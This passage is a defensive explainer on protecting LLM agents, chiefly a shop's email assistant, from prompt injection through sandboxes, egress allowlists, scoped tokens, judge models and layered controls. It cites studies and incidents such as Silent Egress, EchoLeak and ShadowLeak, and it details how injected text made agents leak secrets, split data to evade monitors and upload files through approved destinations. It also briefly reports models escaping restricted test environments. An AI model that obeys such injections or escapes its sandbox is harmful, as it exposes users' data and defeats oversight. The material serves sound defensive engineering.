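- **Control groups** limit how much memory and processor time the container can use and how many processes it can start.
- **System-call filters** refuse system calls that the program does not need.

All three depend on the host's kernel working correctly. An attacker who finds a kernel flaw that a permitted system call can trigger may escape the container.

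Stronger sandboxes put another layer between the isolated program and the host's kernel. gVisor is a program that does much of a kernel's work, handling the container's system calls itself and making only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on hardware simulated by software called a hypervisor. Firecracker runs small virtual machines with very few simulated devices, so they start quickly and leave less code to attack.

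| Sandbox | What handles the program's system calls | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The kernel, except for any calls that a filter refuses |
| gVisor | gVisor, with limited help from the host's kernel | A smaller part of the kernel; the hardware |
| Small virtual machine | Its own kernel | The hypervisor and the hardware |

Aurelius and Vitruvius suggest gVisor or Firecracker for high-risk agents. If the shop's assistant can only call a few fixed functions, an attacker would need to find a bug in its program to run code there, so an ordinary container is probably enough. If staff also let the assistant write and run code to analyse spreadsheets, an injection could make it run the attacker's code, and a stronger barrier would be worthwhile.

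### Files, credentials and network connections

Strong isolation helps little if the sandbox already contains what the attacker wants, so the developer has to decide which files, credentials and connections the agent gets.

Aurelius and Vitruvius recommend temporary containers with read-only system files and an account without administrator rights. An injected agent then cannot modify its own program, and when the session ends, the platform deletes whatever the agent left behind. The deletion does not cover data the shop deliberately keeps, such as any notes its assistant saves about customers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that an injection in an agent's saved memory loads again every time the agent starts.

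Credentials should stay outside the sandbox, where a broker can add them to requests. Network access should also be restricted through egress control, which limits the outside destinations a program can contact, usually with an allowlist. Aurelius and Vitruvius point out that network rules still apply if someone bypasses the guardrail software. The shop's assistant needs to reach only the gateway, the shop's own APIs and the mail service, so its allowlist can be short.

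### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on a developer's own computer. At first it asked permission before changing a file or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) describes a sandbox that lets the agent run commands without asking, as long as they stay within set limits. The sandbox uses features built into Linux and macOS and needs no separate container.

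Sandboxed commands can change files only in the current working directory. They can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the destination and asks the user about new ones. The same limits cover any other program a command starts. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An injected agent with unrestricted network access could send out the keys developers use to log in to other computers, and one with unrestricted file access could alter system files, escape the sandbox and gain network access that way.

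In the cloud version of Claude Code, a credential broker keeps the user's GitHub credentials out of the sandbox. The broker checks a request before adding the real credential, for example to confirm that the agent is changing its assigned branch.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts may indirectly improve security, because Anthropic later reported that users had approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention the more they saw. It did not report whether users considered the remaining prompts more carefully.

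A sandbox also takes work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It can also fail open. Claude Code stops when the sandbox is unavailable only if administrators turn on a setting, according to Claude Almanac, a third-party collection of notes on Claude.

### Different barriers for different users

By 2026 Anthropic was using three kinds of sandbox in its products:

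| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with new files for each session | None of the user's own files | No lasting workspace |
| Claude Code | A restricted process on the user's computer | Can read the user's files, write in the workspace, and use no network by default | The user has to understand commands to approve exceptions |
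| Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | A folder the user selects and a settings folder | Starting a virtual machine |

Cowork has a stronger barrier than Claude Code because Anthropic does not expect office workers to judge whether a command is safe. The user's credentials stay outside Cowork's virtual machine. The agent can have read-only access to a folder, read and write access, or read and write access without permission to delete. The last option would suit a shop that wants its assistant to add notes to a case but not delete them.

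Strict isolation caused practical problems. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and left only the code that the agent executes inside it. Companies also found that their security software could not inspect the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The shop would face the same trade-off, because isolating the assistant can also block monitoring tools.

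Anthropic reports that the established parts of these systems, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, held up, while parts it had built itself failed. This is one company's account of its own products, but it is a good reason for the shop to use standard tools where it can. In 2026, AI laboratories also reported that models had escaped restricted environments during internal tests. These were not prompt injections, because no attacker had planted instructions.

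### The Silent Egress study

Lan, Kaul and colleagues, the eBay researchers who tested Prompt Guard 2, also measured how often a prompt-injected agent sends data out through web requests (*Silent Egress*, February 2026). Their agent was built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the user asked it to summarise a web page, the software automatically fetched the page and added its contents to the model's input, which also contained a made-up secret. The page included an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

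They varied which of four parts of the page held the instruction, such as the title or the main text, whether the link led straight to the page or through redirects, and whether the agent was to send the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all, and counted an attack as successful if the server received a request.

The attack succeeded in 423 runs, or 88.1%. In 95.0% of these, the agent's final answer was harmless, so a user would have received an ordinary summary and a filter that checked only the final answer would have missed the attack. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

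Attacks succeeded in 238 of 240 runs when the agent sent the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when it sent the secret in pieces. Lan and colleagues argue that pieces are harder to detect, because sensitive data appeared in the first request in only 26.3% of those runs, compared with 96.7% when the agent sent the secret whole. This is plausible, but one of their figures must be wrong. They report that sensitive data had appeared within the first three requests in 15.8% of runs, but this share cannot be lower than the share for the first request alone. They tested their defences only against attacks that sent the secret whole.

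For those tests, they chose the most successful type of attack and ran it 30 times with each defence:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A rule in the prompt against following web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the rule and the tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
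| Allowlist of destinations | 100% | 0% |
| Blocking suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Blocking addresses that contain words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Blocking random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the most convincing, because the agent tried to send the secret in every run and the allowlist blocked each attempt because the server was not on the list. The rule against suspicious addresses had an easier test, since its list of forbidden words included one that appeared in the study's own attack addresses.

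The last two results are hard to interpret. Both checks act only after the model has requested a connection, so they should not affect how often it tries, yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% and 0%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but they do not describe how the model could detect it. In the last row, the agent never tried to send anything, so the 0% is not evidence that the check works.

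The 88.1% figure is not a reliable estimate for current products. Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker by putting the secret in the model's input and giving the model almost no other instructions. They suggest that better models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they tested only one model. In other tests, recent models have resisted injections much better. The allowlist would block the same connection whichever model requested it.

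A stronger model can still send data out if the instruction appears to come from its user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's defences in the model did not help against this direct injection because they rely on what the user has asked for. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the attack.

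### Data that leaves through an approved destination

An allowlist stops the agent from contacting unlisted servers but does not control what the agent does at approved ones. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's API, so that address was on its list. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

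Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the current session's credential. It now advises developers to treat each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function at that address. This also corrects its October 2025 account of the Claude Code sandbox, which claimed that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated".

The shop has the same problem with its mail service, because an email to the attacker uses the same connection as a reply to a customer. A proxy that checks only network destinations will allow both, as well as the refund for the intact kettle. However strong the sandbox is, the shop needs a narrow mail token and rules on individual refunds.

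An allowlist is also harder to write for an agent that browses the web. Lan and colleagues note that a sandbox helps little when the agent's job includes web requests, and that attackers may use compromised but legitimate sites to receive data. The shop can avoid much of this risk by not giving its support assistant a general web tool.

### Testing whether a restriction is enforced

In *Beyond Guardrails*, Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa (2026) tested whether removing an agent's file-reading tool stops it from reading files. They placed a file with a random secret outside the agent's workspace. A document that the agent was meant to read contained instructions to open the file and send the secret to a test server. The agent used a small Qwen model and ran in NVIDIA's sandbox software under three configurations: one was permissive, one removed some of the agent's tools, and one protected the file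 and blocked the server at the operating system and network level.

They tested each configuration in two ways. First, a direct probe tried to read the file and contact the server without involving the model. Then they gave the agent its task ten times and checked the results against independent evidence, such as the server's own log:

| Configuration | Direct probes that read the file | Direct probes that reached the server | Agent runs that obtained the secret | Agent runs that reached the server |
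|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Some tools removed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| File and server blocked | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Removing tools did not change how often the agent obtained the secret. In a separate test of the reduced tool set, both valid attempts to read the file had failed, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the file was safe. When the file itself was protected, the agent tried to read it in eight runs and never succeeded. It also completed its legitimate task in eight runs, compared with five in each of the other configurations, so the protection did not make it less useful in this small test.

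With some tools removed, the agent tried to use the network in five runs and never reached the server, but the direct probes reached it every time. The agent may have made a malformed request or run out of time, so Silva and colleagues do not count these failures as evidence that the configuration blocked anything. Even the result of 0 in 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%, though the direct probes and the file's permissions make that result more convincing.

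The shop can test its own sandbox in a similar way. A developer puts a random string in a file that the assistant should not be able to read and sets up a test server that is not on the allowlist. They run a short script inside the sandbox that tries to read the file and contact the server, then check the server's log for any connection. They should also run the script with the restrictions turned off, because a mistyped address would make it fail even if the sandbox blocked nothing.

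The same script can test the gateway by trying to contact the model and the mail service directly. Some guardrail services also report whether they are attached. NVIDIA's adds an identifier to each response that passes through it, and Red Hat's has status fields that show whether its tool-call checks are active. Neither signal shows that the filter would recognise an injection. The developer can also stop the guardrail and send the assistant a harmless test email. If the assistant still answers it, the gateway fails open.

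## What happens when the controls are combined?

Suppose the shop installs every control described so far. An attacker with no account then sends the email that asks about a parcel and tells the assistant to forward customer records. The email goes through the system like this:

1. Ordinary code decodes the email, removes invisible characters and checks the length. The injection is in plain words, so it remains.
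2. The semantic filter scores the text and, in this example, misses the injection.
3. The sender's address matches no customer, so the assistant receives only a mail token for one reply to the sender.
4. The model follows the injection and requests all customer records. The monitor blocks the call, and the database would have refused it anyway.
5. The model tries to email an outside address. The monitor and the mail token permit only a reply to the sender, and the sandbox blocks connections to unlisted servers.

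The attacker gets at most one strange reply. It might repeat the developer's instructions, which are in the model's input, but it contains no customer data.

### Removing one control

| Control removed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Input validation | A way to hide the injection from staff who look at the email |
| Semantic filter | A model that receives every injection, but still no customer records |
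| Narrow tokens, replaced by one broad token | Nothing while the monitor's rules are correct; every record if one rule is too loose |
| Monitor | No records, but a customer could get a refund on an order that is too old, up to the token's limit |
| Sandbox | Nothing through the assistant's fixed functions; free use of the network if a bug lets the attacker run code |

Removing any one control does not give the attacker the customer database. If the shop removes both the narrow tokens and the monitor, the attacker can extract the whole database with one email that passes the filter. A shop that tests its defences by switching them off one at a time would miss this. Five controls form only ten pairs, so the shop could test switching off each pair on a copy of the system.

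Controls that share a component can also fail together. If the filter and the monitor both run at a gateway that fails open, a gateway outage disables both.

### A refund that every control permits

The customer still gets a refund for the intact kettle by claiming that it arrived broken. The email contains no injection for the filter to detect. The token permits one refund on this order. The monitor confirms the date and price and checks that the shop has not already refunded the kettle, and the refunds API is on the sandbox's allowlist. The shop loses £60, the most that the controls allow on this order.

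### The arithmetic of layers

If two controls each miss 10% of attacks, the share that passes both depends on how their failures overlap:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Two controls that each miss 10% of injections will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks, which is no better than using one control alone. At ten injections a day, an average of one gets through every ten days in the first case and one every day in the second.

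Two semantic filters trained on similar data are likely to be near the bad end of this range. If their developers used the same public collections of attacks, both filters were trained without the kinds of attack those collections omit. Both may also rely on the same suspicious words, so an injection phrased as an ordinary request would score low on each.

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, provides figures from which the overlap can be calculated. In this test, a judge model received a task and a proposed tool call, and decided whether the call fitted the task. On 457 harmful and 464 harmless calls in Chinese, two of the judges gave these results:

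| Rule for blocking a call | Harmful calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B blocks it | 96.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini blocks it | 93.0% | 3.2% |
| Both block it | 91.9% | 1.9% |
| Either blocks it | 97.6% | 35.4% |

The last row follows from the other three and means that 2.4% of the harmful calls passed both judges, about ten times the 0.25% expected if the judges failed independently. GPT-4o-mini missed 7% of all harmful calls but about two-thirds of those that Qwen3.5-9B missed. The two models come from different companies, OpenAI and Alibaba, so buying filters from two vendors does not guarantee independent failures.

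Some of the overlap may come from the test itself, because both judges had the same instructions and some calls labelled harmful may have been harmless. Ge checked 108 samples by hand and found no wrong labels, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.7%.

The table also shows that the shop has to choose how to combine two filters. Letting either filter block a call catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, while requiring both to agree does the reverse.

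A filter fails when it doesn't detect an attack's wording, and a token limit fails when the shop has granted too much access, so rewording the email can defeat the filter without changing what the token allows. The shop still can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate the combined rate. If the token blocks nine of the ten goals on a test list, an attacker who knows this will choose the tenth and then work on the wording. The token's advantage is that the shop can list the goals it still allows.

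### A test of four layers

Ge's architecture has four layers: a sandbox, the judge, signed tokens with a format check, and a log that programs can add to but not edit. The full benchmark has 1,081 tool calls, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in Chinese and translated into English. Across both languages, the five language models Ge tried as judges blocked 93.0–98.5% of the calls caused by injections or poisoned documents, and 3.2–37.7% of harmless calls.

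The judges did worse on malicious plugins, add-ons that do their declared job but also something covert. The judges that did not simply block most plugin calls stopped 75–94% of the malicious ones. Malicious calls are hard to recognise because they partly fit the task. Ge argues that the sandbox and permission checks have to stop the ones the judges miss.

Ge then ran 50 harmful and 50 harmless calls through all four layers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

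| Layer | Harmful calls blocked | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 0 | 1.1 ms |
| Judge | 48 of 50 | 966 ms |
| Token and format check | 0 | Under 0.1 ms |
| Log | 0 | 16.5 ms |

The full system blocked 96% of the harmful calls with a median delay of 980 milliseconds, but the judge did all of the blocking. Ge measured how long the sandbox took to start, not whether it would have contained the two calls that the judge missed. The experiment therefore shows that isolation and token checks are fast, but provides almost no evidence of how much protection they add.

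Ge did not measure how many tasks were completed, but the judge wrongly blocked eight of the 50 harmless calls (16%). If an email needs three calls and these errors are independent, only about 59% of harmless emails would get through without a block. Ge suggests skipping the judge for low-risk calls, such as reading a file, which would reduce both wrongful blocks and delay. For Qwen3.5-9B, limiting the length of the judge's answer cut the median delay from about two seconds to 0.3 seconds and barely changed the share of attacks blocked.

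The attacker in these tests did not adapt. When Ge wrote 30 new samples by hand to evade the judges, GPT-4o-mini blocked only 50% of them, and two Qwen models blocked 63%. Adding two more judges of the same kind might not have helped much, because the judges often missed the same calls.

### Adding controls one by one

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured four defences separately and together. Their test system had six agents that analysed financial documents, one of which coordinated the others. They wrote 50 attacks for each of 14 routes into the system and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. Each middle row adds one defence to the rules in the agents' prompts:

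| Defence | Attacks typed by the user | Attacks in tool results | Attacks in messages between agents | Attacks through the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rules only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filtering at every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tokens limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
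| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Filtering helped far more than limited tokens against attacks in tool results, the type closest to the shop's poisoned email. The tokens stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but many attacks evidently succeeded with tools the agent was allowed to use.

If the four defences Paul and Nandy tested had failed independently, the combination would have let through about 1.3% of the attacks on the coordinator. It let through 3.4%, not much better than the 4.5% with traffic detection alone. In the other three columns, the combination did somewhat better than independence would predict. Whether the defences fail together therefore depends on the type of attack, though the number of successful attacks in each column is small.

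Filtering took 12 milliseconds per message and signing took 3, which added 225 milliseconds to a 15-message job of 4.8 seconds. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. If errors are independent, about 29% of harmless jobs of that length would have at least one message flagged, but Paul and Nandy give no figure for completed tasks. They revised the attacks against the prompt rules but not against the four defences. The overall success rate they report, 4.2%, does not match the 3.2% average in their table.

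An experiment on an email assistant gave a much more favourable result for limited permissions. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, took attacks from LLMail-Inject, the public contest, and ran 22,899 of them against an assistant based on GPT-5 mini. The model resisted all but 649, which they then used to test two changes. One split the assistant into a reader, which could only store a summary of the email, and an actor, which could send mail but received only the summary. The other put the summary into a structured format:

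| Configuration | Successful attacks out of 649 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents with separate tools | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured summary | 0 | 0% |

The figure is 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only attacks that had succeeded. A model's output varies, so some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence.

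The separation was also incomplete, because 63.7% of the summaries in the version with both changes still contained injected content. A check for suspicious patterns logged these summaries but did not block them. The zero result therefore depended partly on the actor ignoring the injected content it received. The barrier by Jacob and colleagues did not depend on this, because it let no free text through. Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security vendor Trend Micro, did not test an attacker who adapted to the two agents, and they do not report task completion rates or delay.

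Combining layers that all inspect text may work least well against sophisticated attackers, who matter most. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested a content filter, guardrails and a check on the response. The filter reduced the success of simple attacks by 78%, but of sophisticated attacks by only 42%. The response check stopped about 60% of the attacks that had passed the other two layers. The filter and the response check together added only 68 milliseconds of latency.

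### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Aim's researchers showed that an outsider could send an email that later made Copilot leak internal data, without the employee clicking anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

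Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, list three controls that should have stopped the leak but all failed against the same email. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, an output filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy limited which sites the page could contact.

Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. They did not have to rely on an email passing all three controls by chance. Suppose each control lets through one random attempt in 50. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 attempts, while one who can work on each control separately needs about 50 + 50 + 50 = 150. The shop should therefore return the same refusal whichever control blocked a message, and keep the details in a log for staff.

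Copilot had no effective boundary between the outsider's email and the employee's internal files. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot had never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Willison (2025) called the attack another case of the lethal trifecta, since Copilot had access to private data, read untrusted text and had a way to send data out.

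The repair took about five months. Aim reported the problem in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft first tried unsuccessfully to block the attack's routes in each affected application. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from public information, report that Copilot now removes more kinds of links and images from outside content.

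A later control deals with the missing boundary. Microsoft (2026) describes a setting that stops Copilot from using any email from outside the organisation, so the setting does not need to recognise an attack. It is off by default, and Microsoft has postponed general release to June 2027. The shop could not use such a setting, because its assistant exists to answer outsiders.

A similar vulnerability, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Egress control has to operate where the agent runs. In this case the data left from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and network might not have detected the leak.

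### Filters first or permissions first?

A filter is usually easier to add than a new permission system, because it can process every text the assistant receives and the shop does not have to redesign its APIs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) supports starting with a filter. It tested a model that cleans tool results before the agent receives them and found security similar to or better than CaMeL's on existing benchmarks. The agent with this filter used about half as many input tokens as an undefended one, whereas CaMeL increases token use. Strict controls on actions can also prevent a lot of useful work, as Progent did on open-ended tasks. However, the subtitle of *Indirect Prompt Injections* raises the question of whether the field needs stronger benchmarks, and a good result on a weak benchmark could disappear once attackers adapt.

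The case for starting with permissions and isolation is that they work even if nobody recognises the attack. Microsoft (2025) says its approach does not depend on blocking every injection. The company prefers deterministic controls where possible and uses classifiers to make attacks harder. Lan and colleagues' Silent Egress test supports this preference, because the allowlist stopped every leak while rules and tags in the prompt did not.

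The choice depends partly on how much a successful attack can damage:

expected loss = attempts × share that succeed × damage per success

A filter reduces the share of attacks that succeed, while limited permissions mainly reduce the damage from those that do. Suppose the shop has 50,000 customers and a broad token exposes all their records. A token limited to one customer would expose only one record. A filter would have to stop 99.998% of attacks to reduce the expected number of stolen records as much, and keep doing so as attackers adapted. This is a strong reason to limit permissions first when an agent has access to valuable data or money.

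Limiting permissions does not prevent harm that requires no permissions, such as a misleading summary. A filter may be the only automatic control with any chance of catching such a summary.

### Priorities for three kinds of system

| System | First priority | Next | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that reads only public pages | Filters on input and output | Limits on links and images | Wrong or offensive answers |
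| Email assistant | Tokens for one customer and fixed recipients | Rules on refunds, then a filter | False but valid requests |
| Coding agent | A sandbox for files and network, with credentials outside it | A token for one repository, then filters on tool results | Harmful changes to code it is allowed to edit |

A chatbot that answers questions from a shop's public returns policy has no private data to leak and no tools to misuse, so narrow tokens would limit almost nothing and filters deserve most of the effort. Chu (2026) similarly says in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that filtering inputs and outputs covers a model that answers one question and keeps no memory, but that an attacker can also reach an agent through its memory, its tools or other agents.

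A read-only chatbot can still leak data. When Aim's researchers attacked Copilot, it could not send emails by itself, but it could read internal files and display answers that leaked them. A chatbot with access to private documents first needs limits on which of them it can read, and then strict checks on the links and images in its answers.

For the email assistant, the shop knows in advance which customer each case concerns and where the reply should go, so it can set tight permissions without predicting what the email will say. The shop adds the filter later, mainly to stop crude attacks and alert staff to repeated attempts. If the assistant can only call a few fixed functions, the shop can also delay adding a strong sandbox.

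A coding agent needs to run commands that its developer can't list in advance. Detailed rules for each command would block much of its work or allow too much. A sandbox applies the same limits to every command, including any that come from an injection. Filters can then reduce the number of injections the agent follows, as Anthropic's probes did in the company's coding tests.

The sandbox does not stop the agent from writing harmful code into the project it is supposed to edit. That code can do damage later, when the company runs it on a machine with customer data and broader permissions. Someone therefore has to review the agent's changes before they leave the sandbox.
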